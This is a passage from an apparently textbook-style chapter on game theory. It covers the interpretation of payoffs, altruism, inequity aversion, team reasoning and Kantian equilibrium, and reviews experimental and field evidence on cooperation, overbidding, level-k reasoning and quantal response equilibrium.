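The first claim lets us write down a payoff function, and the second implies that players choose best responses. The definitions of dominance, best response and Nash equilibrium compare a player's payoffs only with that same player's other payoffs, so they apply whatever the player cares about. Suppose player I in the Prisoner's Dilemma is player II's mother and cares only about keeping him out of prison. Refusing then gives her 4 if he confesses and 3 if he refuses, while confessing gives her 2 and 0. Refusing is therefore strictly dominant for her, and she fits the first two claims. Gintis (2005) calls this a "thin" concept of rationality because it restricts the form of people's preferences but not their content.

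The assumption that players are selfish usually comes in when economists apply the theory. To predict anything, they have to specify the payoffs, and the simplest choice is money or profit. As early as 1881, Francis Edgeworth wrote that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. But he thought real people were mostly "impure" egoists, and he defended the assumption only for war and trade. If a prediction based on money payoffs fails, the players may still have been rational but cared about something besides money.

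### Two saints in a dilemma

Unselfish players can face a Prisoner's Dilemma too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an aid agency asks two saintly women to nominate a city for its donation. Mother Theresa wants only to feed the children of Calcutta, and Mother Juanita wants only to feed the children of Bogotá. The agency gives most if they nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's city, and least if each nominates her own. Suppose these amounts are $8 million, $6 million and $4 million, and the agency divides the money equally between the cities nominated. Calcutta and Bogotá then receive, in millions:

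| | Juanita nominates Bogotá | Juanita nominates Calcutta |
|---|---|---|
| **Theresa nominates Calcutta** | 2, 2 | 8, 0 |
| **Theresa nominates Bogotá** | 0, 8 | 3, 3 |

Each woman's dominant strategy is to nominate her own city, so each city gets $2 million when it could have had $3 million. Neither wants anything for herself. The dilemma arises because they have different aims. If both cared equally about all the children, it would disappear, because they would want to nominate the same city, whichever it was, and raise $8 million.

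### Payoffs as revealed preferences

Some economists go further and deny that payoffs describe motives at all. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define utility by what people choose. On this *revealed-preference* reading, an agent's utility function summarises a consistent pattern of choices, and agents maximise their utility by definition. Bees, firms and countries can all have utility functions in this sense, whether or not they have feelings.

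The game theorist Ken Binmore applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If player I would confess on learning that player II had refused, we give player I a higher payoff for confessing alone than for mutual refusal. We set player I's other two payoffs in the same way, by asking what player I would do on learning that player II had confessed. If player I would confess in both cases, confessing is strictly dominant. Binmore thinks it is nonsense to say that player I confesses *because* the payoff is higher, since the payoff is higher only because player I would confess.

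Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, objects that choices in a game can't define the payoffs of that game. He takes an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth:

| Outcome | Darcy | Elizabeth |
|---|---|---|
| Darcy doesn't propose | 2 | 2 |
| Darcy proposes, Elizabeth accepts | 3 | 1 |
| Darcy proposes, Elizabeth refuses | 1 | 3 |

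Darcy stays silent because Elizabeth would refuse him. An observer who saw only his silence could easily conclude that he would rather not marry her, although marrying her is what he wants most. We also couldn't learn his preference by offering him a choice between acceptance and refusal, because that choice belongs to Elizabeth.

We can still ask what Darcy would choose if the decision were his, but then we rely on a hypothetical choice that nobody can observe. Lehtinen concludes that payoffs represent preferences that players already have. He agrees with Binmore that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma should confess, but because he finds the dominance argument compelling, not because the payoffs make it true by definition. Neither needs to assume that players are selfish.

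### Sen's rational fools

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought this way of dealing with selfishness was too easy. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he wrote that a consistent person will appear to maximise their own utility "in this enchanted world of definitions", whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. The same ranking has to describe what a person chooses, what is good for them and what they think they ought to do. Sen called someone with no use for these distinctions a rational fool.

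He distinguished two ways of being concerned for others. *Sympathy* means that other people's welfare affects your own, as when knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick. *Commitment* means choosing something that you expect to leave you worse off than another available option. You show commitment if knowing about the torture doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

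Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one, he would have nothing to complain about. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to a rule of good manners, which he expected his friend to follow too.

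Sympathy is easy to put into a payoff function, but commitment is harder. Sen described acting on sympathy as "in an important sense egoistic", since you are pleased at other people's pleasure. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the reason for a choice, not its effect on the person's welfare, sets commitment apart, so a committed act could benefit the person who does it. Sen later added, in *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even if those goals are unselfish.

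Sen proposed *meta-rankings*, which are rankings of preference orderings, in place of a single ranking. A smoker might prefer smoking to not smoking but rank a non-smoker's preferences above their own. A payoff function represents only the preference for smoking.

Binmore answers that sympathy and commitment both belong in the payoffs. We should include every motive when we set up the game, then leave the payoffs alone while we analyse it. This works for predicting choices, but the payoffs then no longer measure how well off people are. Suppose a prisoner refuses to confess out of loyalty, knowing that the partner will confess. We would have to give that outcome a higher payoff than mutual confession, even though it brings the prisoner five more years in prison and perhaps no satisfaction. If we then call an outcome Pareto efficient, we are describing the players' rankings, not their welfare.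 Sen's criticism therefore seems to matter more when people use payoffs to judge outcomes than when they use them to predict behaviour.

### Can a theory that allows any preference explain anything?

If players may want anything, the theory can seem impossible to prove wrong. The claim that everyone is selfish has a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on egoism compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with one who pushes somebody else onto it. If doing what you most want counts as selfish, the two soldiers are equally selfish, and we learn nothing about either soldier by calling him selfish.

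Sen complained that economists explain behaviour by preferences and then define preferences by behaviour, which makes for "a remarkably mute theory". He granted that the theory isn't empty, because people can be inconsistent. If you choose $x$ over $y$ one day and $y$ over $x$ the next, no single ranking fits both choices. But you may like variety, or your tastes may have changed, and both are hard to rule out.

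It is harder still if people care about how they choose. A guest might take the small slice of cake when offered small or medium, but the medium slice when a large one is also available. These choices seem inconsistent if we describe outcomes only by the size of the slice. But the guest may only want to avoid taking the largest slice, in which case "medium" and "medium when it is the largest" are different outcomes. The redescription is reasonable here, but if we can redescribe outcomes whenever we like, we can make any behaviour consistent.

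Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, accepts that we can fit a utility function to any behaviour if we include enough parameters. He says this is a "tautological exercise" unless the function predicts what people will do in new situations. That seems the right test. If we estimate from one game how much a person cares about others, we can predict their choices in a second game, and the prediction may be false.

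Binmore doubts that the utility functions economists have fitted to generous behaviour in experiments pass this test. He accepts that people care about each other, and thinks most of us will make small sacrifices for strangers. But if people's behaviour changes as they learn, a function fitted to beginners won't predict what they do once they have experience. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, finds support for this view in recent experiments. The dispute is about what people want, and both sides can use the same definition of equilibrium.

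### Altruism in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 0 measure only how each prisoner fares personally, on a scale that lets us compare the two prisoners. Each prisoner's payoff is now their own number plus $a$ times the other's, where $a$ is at least 0. A selfish prisoner has $a = 0$, and one who cares equally about both has $a = 1$. The game becomes:

| | Player II confesses | Player II refuses |
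|---|---|---|
| **Player I confesses** | $2+2a,\; 2+2a$ | $4,\; 4a$ |
| **Player I refuses** | $4a,\; 4$ | $3+3a,\; 3+3a$ |

If player II refuses, player I does better by refusing when $3 + 3a > 4$, which means when $a > ⅓$. If player II confesses, player I does better by refusing when $4a > 2 + 2a$, which means when $a > 1$. There are therefore three cases:

- If $a$ is below ⅓, confessing is still strictly dominant. A little altruism changes nothing.
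- If $a$ is between ⅓ and 1, mutual refusal and mutual confession are both strict equilibria.
- If $a$ is above 1, refusing is strictly dominant.

Altruism has to be surprisingly strong to guarantee refusal. Even at $a = 1$, mutual confession remains an equilibrium, though not a strict one, because if the partner confesses, the two players' personal payoffs add up to 4 whether the altruist confesses or refuses.

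In the middle range, what a prisoner should do depends on trust as well as altruism. If player I thinks that player II will refuse with probability $q$, refusing is better when

$$q > \frac{2 - 2a}{1 + a}.$$

| Weight on the other prisoner, $a$ | Refusing is better if $q$ is above |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 22% |

Two prisoners who each care half as much about the other as about themselves may both confess if neither is confident that the other will stay silent.

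Whether there is a middle range depends on the payoffs. With Osborne's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both conditions become $a > ½$, so the game changes directly from one in which confessing is dominant to one in which refusing is dominant. Our version has a middle range because a prisoner loses 2 by refusing when the partner confesses, but only 1 by refusing when the partner also refuses.

We could also suppose that each prisoner cares about the other's whole payoff, including the part that comes from altruism. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the personal numbers and $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the payoffs, so that $v_1 = x_1 + a v_2$ and $v_2 = x_2 + a v_1$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

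$$v_1 = \frac{x_1 + a x_2}{1 - a^2}.$$

As long as $a$ is below 1, this is the earlier payoff multiplied by a positive constant, so the best responses are the same.

### Inequity aversion

People may care about fairness more than about each other's welfare. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of *inequity aversion*, in which people dislike having less than others and also, usually to a smaller degree, dislike having more. With two players, player $i$'s payoff is

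$$x_i - \alpha \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0),$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the amounts that the two players receive, $\alpha$ measures the dislike of being behind and $\beta$ the dislike of being ahead. If we treat the numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma as sums of money, the payoffs are:

| | Player II confesses | Player II refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player I confesses** | $2,\; 2$ | $4 - 4\beta,\; -4\alpha$ |
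| **Player I refuses** | $-4\alpha,\; 4 - 4\beta$ | $3,\; 3$ |

Mutual refusal is an equilibrium if $3 \ge 4 - 4\beta$ for both players, so each player's $\beta$ must be at least ¼. If one of them doesn't mind being ahead, that player will confess, and the other should then confess too.

Unlike altruism, inequity aversion never makes refusing dominant. If the other player confesses, a player who refuses gets less money than by confessing and also resents being behind, so mutual confession is always a strict equilibrium. The more a player dislikes being behind, the surer they must be that the other will refuse before refusing themselves. With $\beta = ½$, a player should refuse if the probability that the other refuses is above 67% when $\alpha = 0$, or above 86% when $\alpha = 1$.

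The model is only useful if we can find out what $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. Binmore reports the economist Avner Shaked's objection that the data Fehr and Schmidt used to estimate them only narrow them down to a range. If Fehr and Schmidt chose values within that range with other games in mind, the model's success with those games is weaker evidence for it.

### Team reasoning

Altruism and fairness can change the payoffs, but the players still choose best responses to what they expect of each other. Neither helps with a simple game known as Hi-Lo:

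| | $t_1$ | $t_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$s_1$** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **$s_2$** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players should obviously choose $s_1$ and $t_1$, but it is hard to say what is wrong with $(s_2, t_2)$, which is also a strict equilibrium. Player I should choose $s_1$ if player II will choose $t_1$ with a probability above 1/11. But player II will choose $t_1$ if player I is likely enough to choose $s_1$, so the reasoning is circular. Common knowledge of rationality doesn't resolve this, because all four strategies are rationalizable.

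Because both players get the same payoff in every cell, making them altruistic multiplies every payoff by $1 + a$, which leaves their best responses unchanged, and making them averse to inequity doesn't change the payoffs at all. The psychologist Andrew Colman argues more generally that transforming the payoffs doesn't adequately solve problems of this kind. Payoff dominance and risk dominance both select $(s_1, t_1)$, but, as in Aumann's game, neither follows from rationality alone.

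Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that players can reason differently. Each player asks "What should *we* do?" instead of "What should I do, given what you will do?":

1. The player identifies with a group made up of both players.
2. The player ranks the combinations of strategies by how good they are for the group.
3. The player finds the best combination, which here is $(s_1, t_1)$.
4. The player does their own part in it.

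A team reasoner can find the best combination without first predicting the other player's choice, so the circularity doesn't arise. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that choosing $s_1$ is rational if a player identifies with the group. Their argument leaves open when people identify with a group. Sen had already pointed out that many commitments are to groups larger than oneself but smaller than humanity, such as a class or community.

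In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a team that wants the highest total payoff will choose mutual refusal, which gives a total of 6. The other three cells each give 4. Bacharach's team reasoners allow for the possibility that their partner doesn't identify with the team, and look for the plan that is best on average. Suppose that each player identifies with the team with probability $w$, and that players who don't identify always confess. If those who do identify refuse, the expected total is $4 + 2w^2$, compared with 4 if everyone confesses. They should therefore refuse however small $w$ is, because the total is no lower when one prisoner confesses than when both do. If a lone refuser got −2 instead of 0, refusing would be the better plan only if $w$ were above ⅔.

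In Sugden's more cautious version, team reasoners have a reason to do their part only if they are assured that the others will do theirs. His team reasoner wouldn't refuse to confess if their partner was probably going to confess, even if refusing didn't make the total worse.

### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer changes the reasoning in another way. His players each care about their own payoff, but they ask which strategy they would want everyone to use. In a symmetric game, a strategy $s$ is a *simple Kantian equilibrium* if

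$$u_i(s, s, \dots, s) \ge u_i(t, t, \dots, t) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } t.$$

A Nash player compares changes in one strategy while the others stay fixed. A Kantian player compares changes that everybody makes together.

If both prisoners confess with probability $p$, each has an expected payoff of

$$2p^2 + 4p(1-p) + 3(1-p)^2 = 2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 0$, so with these payoffs Kantian prisoners always refuse. If the lone confessor's payoff rises from 4 to 10, the expected payoff becomes $3 + 4p - 5p^2$, which is highest at $p = 0.4$. Each prisoner would then want both of them to confess with probability 0.4, which gives each an expected payoff of 3.8, compared with 3 if both always refuse.

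When strategies are quantities and the players aren't identical, Roemer asks whether anyone would want all of them to scale their quantities up or down by the same factor. In Cournot's duopoly, multiplying both outputs by $r$ gives firm 1 a profit of

$$r q_1 \bigl(90 - r(q_1 + q_2)\bigr).$$

The firm is content with $r = 1$ only if total output is 45, and the same is true of firm 2. Kantian firms would therefore produce the monopoly output without Cournot's "formal engagement". This leaves buyers worse off, so Kantian reasoning can help those who use it at the expense of everyone else.

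### Is this changing the subject?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that anyone who solves a game by quietly changing its payoffs is analyzing a different game. The objection is right about altruism. If two prisoners have $a = ½$, they aren't in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so showing that they can both refuse in equilibrium doesn't show that players in a real dilemma can. The altruism model may still describe the two prisoners correctly.

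Team reasoners and Kantians are a more difficult case, because their payoffs stay the same. They give up the second of the three claims, that each player chooses what they most prefer given their beliefs about the others. Whether they are still playing a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on what payoffs are. On Binmore's reading, if a player would refuse to confess even after learning that the partner had refused, that choice shows that mutual refusal has a higher payoff for the player than confessing alone, so the game was never a Prisoner's Dilemma. On Lehtinen's reading, a player can prefer to confess alone and still refuse, although Lehtinen would call this player individually irrational.

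Hi-Lo is the strongest example in favor of team reasoning. Nobody has to sacrifice anything, and the players reach an equilibrium. We could get the same result by adding a bonus of more than 1 to a player's payoff for choosing $s_1$ or $t_1$, but that would assume the choice we wanted to explain. It seems more natural to accept that people sometimes think as a group.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a worse case, because a player who expects the partner to refuse can gain by confessing. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, recalls silently rehearsing objections when his mother asked "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" An obvious objection is that everybody won't behave like that just because one child does. Kantians can reply that they refuse because they think it unfair to make an exception for themselves, not because they predict that others will copy them. Sen called this kind of reason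 commitment. But confessors still do better against any partner, so if people copy whoever does best, Kantians will disappear unless, for example, they have a good chance of meeting each other or of facing the same partner again.

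## How people play in experiments

Experimenters can give people a matrix and pay them what it says, but the matrix then lists money, not payoffs in the theory's sense. If people don't play the equilibrium of the money game, there are several possible reasons:

- They care about something besides their own money.
- They expect the others to depart from the equilibrium, in which case it may not be a best response.
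- They haven't worked out what their best response is.

A well-designed experiment rules out at least one of these. If a game has a strictly dominant strategy, someone who only wants money can ignore what the other player might do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, subjects play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against robots, so kindness to an opponent can't explain their choices. Experimenters can also ask subjects what they expect others to do, or let them play many times against new opponents so they can learn.

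People often depart from equilibrium. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses data on 78,657 people from more than 35 countries who played eight well-known games on a classroom platform, including Cournot competition and a public goods game. Some people chose the equilibrium action and some chose the action that maximises everyone's total payoff, but choices varied widely and many people chose neither.

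### One-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas

Experimenters usually say "cooperate" for refusing to confess and "defect" for confessing. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) used eight versions of the game in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 500 points, and the other amounts varied. In one version, a lone defector got 600, mutual defectors got 200 each and a lone cooperator got 90. Players didn't learn what their partners had done until the end, so they couldn't build a reputation or learn from experience.

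| Subjects | Versions each person played | Cooperation, lowest to highest version |
|---|---|---|
| 162 students | 8 | 28–49% |
| 160 online workers | 8 | 40–60% |
| 1,609 online workers | 1 | 47–64% |

About half of the people who played only once cooperated, even though defecting earns more money whatever the partner does. Raising the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection from 100 points to 300 increased cooperation among these people by about seven percentage points. A higher reward for defecting while the partner cooperates reduced cooperation only when the same people saw several versions of the game and could compare them.

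Friederike Mengel's earlier meta-analysis of 73 games found that the risk of being the lone cooperator mattered most. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data and found that only 36 of the games were Prisoner's Dilemmas in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. The risk had no significant effect in those games, though the sample is small.

Players also estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate. In the experiment with 1,609 people, someone certain that the partner would cooperate was about 57 percentage points more likely to cooperate than someone certain that the partner would defect. This belief would make no difference to players who cared only about money, but it should matter to the moderately altruistic or inequity-averse players of the previous section, who want to cooperate only with a cooperator. The evidence isn't conclusive, because deciding to cooperate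 may itself lead people to expect that others will too.

If cooperation depends on what players believe about each other, a group that cooperates more is not necessarily more altruistic. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, models players who don't know how altruistic their partners are. When the loss from cooperating alone is larger than the gain from defecting alone, the same payoffs and the same distribution of altruism can support one equilibrium in which people cooperate and another in which they don't.

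### Repeated dilemmas

In Flood and Dresher's 1950 experiment, the same two players played 100 rounds and cooperated fairly often. Nash replied, in a note that Goeree and Holt quote, that the players were really playing "one large multi-move game". If both players know which round is the last, backward induction still implies that they should defect in every round, just as it implies that the incumbent in the chain-store paradox should never fight.

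Experiments disagreed about whether people learn to reason backwards in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five of them, with 340 subjects in total. Average cooperation rose with experience when a match had more than eight rounds and fell when it had fewer. Longer games might be harder to reason backwards through, but they also make cooperation more valuable.

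To separate these explanations, Embrey and colleagues ran a new experiment in which students played 20 or 30 matches, each against a new partner. Each player earned 51 a round when both cooperated and 39 when both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 87 and the cooperator 5 in the "difficult" game, compared with 63 and 22 in the "easy" game.

Suppose a player is choosing between always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects, and expects the partner to use one of these strategies too. In eight rounds of the difficult game, the total earnings are:

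| | Partner cooperates conditionally | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate conditionally** | 408 | 278 |
| **Always defect** | 360 | 312 |

Conditional cooperation is better if the partner has at least a 34/82, or 41%, chance of doing the same. The four versions of the experiment compare as follows:

| Game | Chance needed | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | First-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
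|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% |

The two games in the middle require the same chance, and their first-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly, although one game needs twice as many steps of backward induction. The difficulty of backward induction therefore doesn't seem to explain why people cooperate more in longer games.

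Players learned something like backward induction, but slowly. They came to use strategies of the form "cooperate until round $m$, then defect, and defect earlier if the partner does". In the easy eight-round game, the share of play consistent with such a strategy rose from 57% in the first match to 89% in the last. The best response to a partner who plans to defect from round 5 is to defect from round 4, so cooperation unravels from the end. But players were also learning to cooperate in the early rounds, which hid the unraveling in the overall cooperation rate. That rate was 48% in the first match, 61% in the eighth and 52% in the thirtieth.

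A much longer experiment, which Embrey and colleagues describe, suggests that the unraveling can stop. Andrew Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty weekdays. Cooperation mostly stabilised after the first week, because about 40% of the players never defected first, even when this significantly reduced their earnings. These players had plenty of chances to notice that defecting first paid more, so their behaviour seems to reflect what they wanted.

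### Overbidding

Second-price auctions are a cleaner test of reasoning, because kindness doesn't explain bids above the item's value. Bidding one's value is weakly dominant, yet people often bid more. In *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (2026), bids averaged 15% to 35% above value, depending on the entry rules, and overbidding continued in later rounds. In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021), 39% of 460 bids were above value and 18% were exactly equal to it. Even counting bids within one token of value, only 28% followed the dominant strategy.

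One reason people don't learn to stop overbidding in second-price auctions is that it costs them little. Suppose an item is worth $100 to you and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200. Bidding $110 instead of $100 changes the result only if that rival bid is between $100 and $110. This happens 5% of the time, and you then lose $5 on average. The expected loss is therefore 25 cents, compared with an expected profit of $25 from bidding your value. The higher bid makes no difference in the other 95% of auctions, and when you win one of these at a profit, it may seem to have helped.

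Georganas, Levin and McGee (2016) propose that bidders understand that bidding higher can bring both gains and losses, but overestimate the extra chance of winning or underestimate the losses. Bidders might also enjoy winning, or want to make a rival pay more, so overbidding alone doesn't prove that they reason badly.

Better evidence comes from ascending auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. Staying in until the price reaches your value is again a dominant strategy. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found in 1987 that people follow it much more closely than in a sealed-bid auction. Since bidders who enjoy winning or dislike their rivals could act on those feelings in either auction, the difference suggests that many people don't see the dominant strategy when bids are sealed.

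Shengwu Li explained in 2017 why the dominant strategy might be easier to see in an ascending auction than in a second-price sealed-bid auction. In the ascending auction, once the price is above your value, leaving gives you 0 and staying can't give you more, so you don't have to think about what the others will do. With sealed bids, a bid above your value could still earn a large profit if the rival bids are low. To see that it is a mistake, you have to notice that bidding your value would earn the same profit in that case.

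### Guessing two thirds of the average

Games without a dominant strategy test how far people reason about each other. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, groups of 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average won a fixed prize. The average can't be above 100, so guessing more than 66.7 makes no sense. If nobody does, guessing more than 44.4 makes no sense either. Repeating this reasoning eliminates every number except 0, which is the only equilibrium.

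In the first round the average guess was about 37, and nobody chose 0. When the same groups played again, guesses fell from round to round, but after four rounds they still hadn't reached 0.

Only the closest guess wins, so altruism can't explain much of this. People may still be able to reason all the way to 0, because a player who understands the equilibrium should guess higher if the others don't understand it. Two thirds of 37 is about 25, so a guess of 0 in the first round would have missed the target by about 25.

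*Level-k* models describe this kind of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, for example at random. A level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays a best response to level 1, and so on. If level-0 guesses average 50, then in a large group the higher levels guess

$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k,$$

which is about 33 for level 1, 22 for level 2 and 15 for level 3. Many of Nagel's subjects chose numbers near 33 and 22.

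*General Social Agents* (2025) describes a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed to measure levels of reasoning more directly. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is the obvious choice for someone who ignores the other player, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. The game has no pure equilibrium. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, players ask for 15, 16 or 17 about 70% of the time. Arad and Rubinstein's subjects instead made the choices of levels 1 to 3, asking for 17, 18 or 19, about three quarters of the time.

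We still can't tell from a single number why a person chose it. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) studies messages between teammates in both kinds of game, which let researchers read people's reasons. Researchers can also ask people for their beliefs. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) sorts subjects by how likely they thought each of ten strategies was. The largest group, of 56 people, gave every strategy 10%. A level-1 player who faces a random opponent would hold these beliefs, but some people may have divided the total equally because they had no idea.

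### Treasures and contradictions

In games with a dominant strategy, players at every level of reasoning above 0 use it, so limited depth of reasoning can't explain cooperation or overbidding. It also can't easily explain why people play the equilibrium of one game but not of another that takes just as many steps to solve.

Goeree and Holt collected pairs of this kind. In most of them, 50 students who had already played a different game played each version once for money. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the player with the higher claim also pays the other a penalty of $R$ cents. If the claims are equal, nobody pays a penalty. Whenever $R$ is more than 1, a player does better by claiming slightly less than the other, so elimination leaves only 180.

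When the penalty $R$ was 180 cents, almost 80% of people chose the equilibrium claim of 180, and the average claim was 201. When $R$ was 5, about the same proportion chose the highest possible claim, and the average was 280. The equilibrium is the same in both games, but claiming more than the other player costs much more when $R$ is 180. If the other player claims 280, claiming 300 earns 275 cents when $R$ is 5 but only 100 when $R$ is 180. The equilibrium claim would earn 185 cents when $R$ is 5.

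The difference persists with experience. Goeree, Holt and their colleagues also had people repeatedly play a version with claims from 80 to 200 against changing partners. With a penalty of 5, the average claim rose from about 180 to 195, further from the equilibrium of 80. With a penalty of 80, the average ended at 81.

They also tested the three versions of matching pennies whose equilibria appear earlier. Only Row's payoff at (Top, Left) changes:

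| Row's payoff at (Top, Left) | Row plays Top, predicted | Row plays Top, observed | Column plays Left, predicted | Column plays Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |

The equilibrium prediction for Row fails badly in two of the three games, but Row's choices were sensible given what Column did. When Column plays Left 16% of the time, Top earns an average of 84.8 cents and Bottom earns 73.6. The two would have been equally good if Column had played Left 12.5% of the time, so a small departure by Column was enough to make Top the only best response. The mistake was to assume that play would settle exactly where Row is indifferent. In similar experiments by Jack Ochs, players in Row's position still favoured Top after as many as 50 rounds.

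Costs also affect whether people believe empty threats. In one game, the first player can make a move that hurts the second player, who can then punish it. Subgame perfection rules out punishment because it costs the punisher money. When punishing cost 40 cents, 88% of first players ignored the threat and nobody punished them. When it cost 2 cents, only about a third of pairs reached the subgame-perfect outcome. In another third the first player gave in to the threat, and in the rest the second player carried it out. Preferences could explain this, since an annoyed player may gladly pay 2 cents for revenge.

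Fairness probably matters in bargaining too. In one game, the first player proposes how to split $5, and the second player can accept or refuse and propose how to split a smaller sum. When the smaller sum was $2, the first player should have demanded about $3, and the average demand was $2.83. When it was 50 cents, the first player should have demanded about $4.50, but the average was only $3.38. Second players often rejected the higher demands, although accepting would have earned them more.

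### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

Professional athletes have much more practice and much more at stake. A penalty kick is close to a zero-sum game in which the kicker and the goalkeeper both choose a side. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 kicks in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003). Kickers scored at the following rates, with the sides mirrored for left-footed kickers:

| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
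|---|---|---|
| **Kicker goes left** | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| **Kicker goes right** | 92.9% | 69.9% |

In equilibrium, the kicker should go left 38.5% of the time and the goalkeeper 42.0%. The actual figures were 40.0% and 42.3%.

In equilibrium, a tennis server should win equally often whichever side the serve goes to, because otherwise the server could win more by using the better side more often. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders tested this in 2023 with nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. The prediction was very accurate for men and somewhat less so for women, and higher-ranked players were closer to it. An earlier study of Wimbledon by Mark Walker and Wooders found that servers won about equally often on each side but switched the direction of their serves too often for their choices to be random.

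These results show that people can reach a mixed equilibrium, at least in a zero-sum game they have practised for years. The skill may not transfer to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers also played close to equilibrium in a laboratory card game, but Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley found in 2010 that professionals did no better than students.

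### Quantal response equilibrium

Goeree and Holt's results suggest that people make mistakes, and make fewer of them when mistakes are expensive. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this into an equilibrium concept in 1995. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players choose better strategies more often, but not always. In the usual logit version, player $i$ uses strategy $a$ with probability

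$$\sigma_i(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a, \sigma_{-i})}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u_i(b, \sigma_{-i})}},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how sensitive players are to differences in payoff. If $\lambda$ is 0, they choose at random. As $\lambda$ grows, they come closer to always playing a best response, and the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. Players know that the others make mistakes too, so their beliefs about each other are correct.

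For matching pennies with the 320-cent payoff, let $p$ be the probability of Top and $q$ the probability of Left. The conditions become

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(320q - 40)}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(40 - 80p)}}.$$

Solving them for several values of $\lambda$ gives:

| $\lambda$ (per cent of a dollar) | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 83% | 37% |
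| 0.05 | 82% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 15% |
| 1 | 52% | 13% |
| **Observed** | **96%** | **16%** |

The model correctly predicts that Row favours Top. If Row sometimes makes mistakes, Row can play Top 80% of the time only if Top has the higher expected payoff, so Column must play Left more often than in the Nash equilibrium. But no value of $\lambda$ makes Row play Top more than about 85% of the time, so this version doesn't fully fit the data.

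Level-k reasoning fits the observed choices better here. Against a Column who chooses at random, Top earns Row an average of 180 and Bottom 60, so a level-1 Row plays Top. A level-1 Column is indifferent, because Left and Right both earn an average of 60 against a random Row, but a level-2 Column expects Top and plays Right. If two thirds of Columns are level 2 and the rest are level 1 and choose at random, about 83% play Right, close to the observed 84%.

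### Do these models fit too much?

I chose the shares of the two levels in that calculation to match the data, which is exactly what critics object to.

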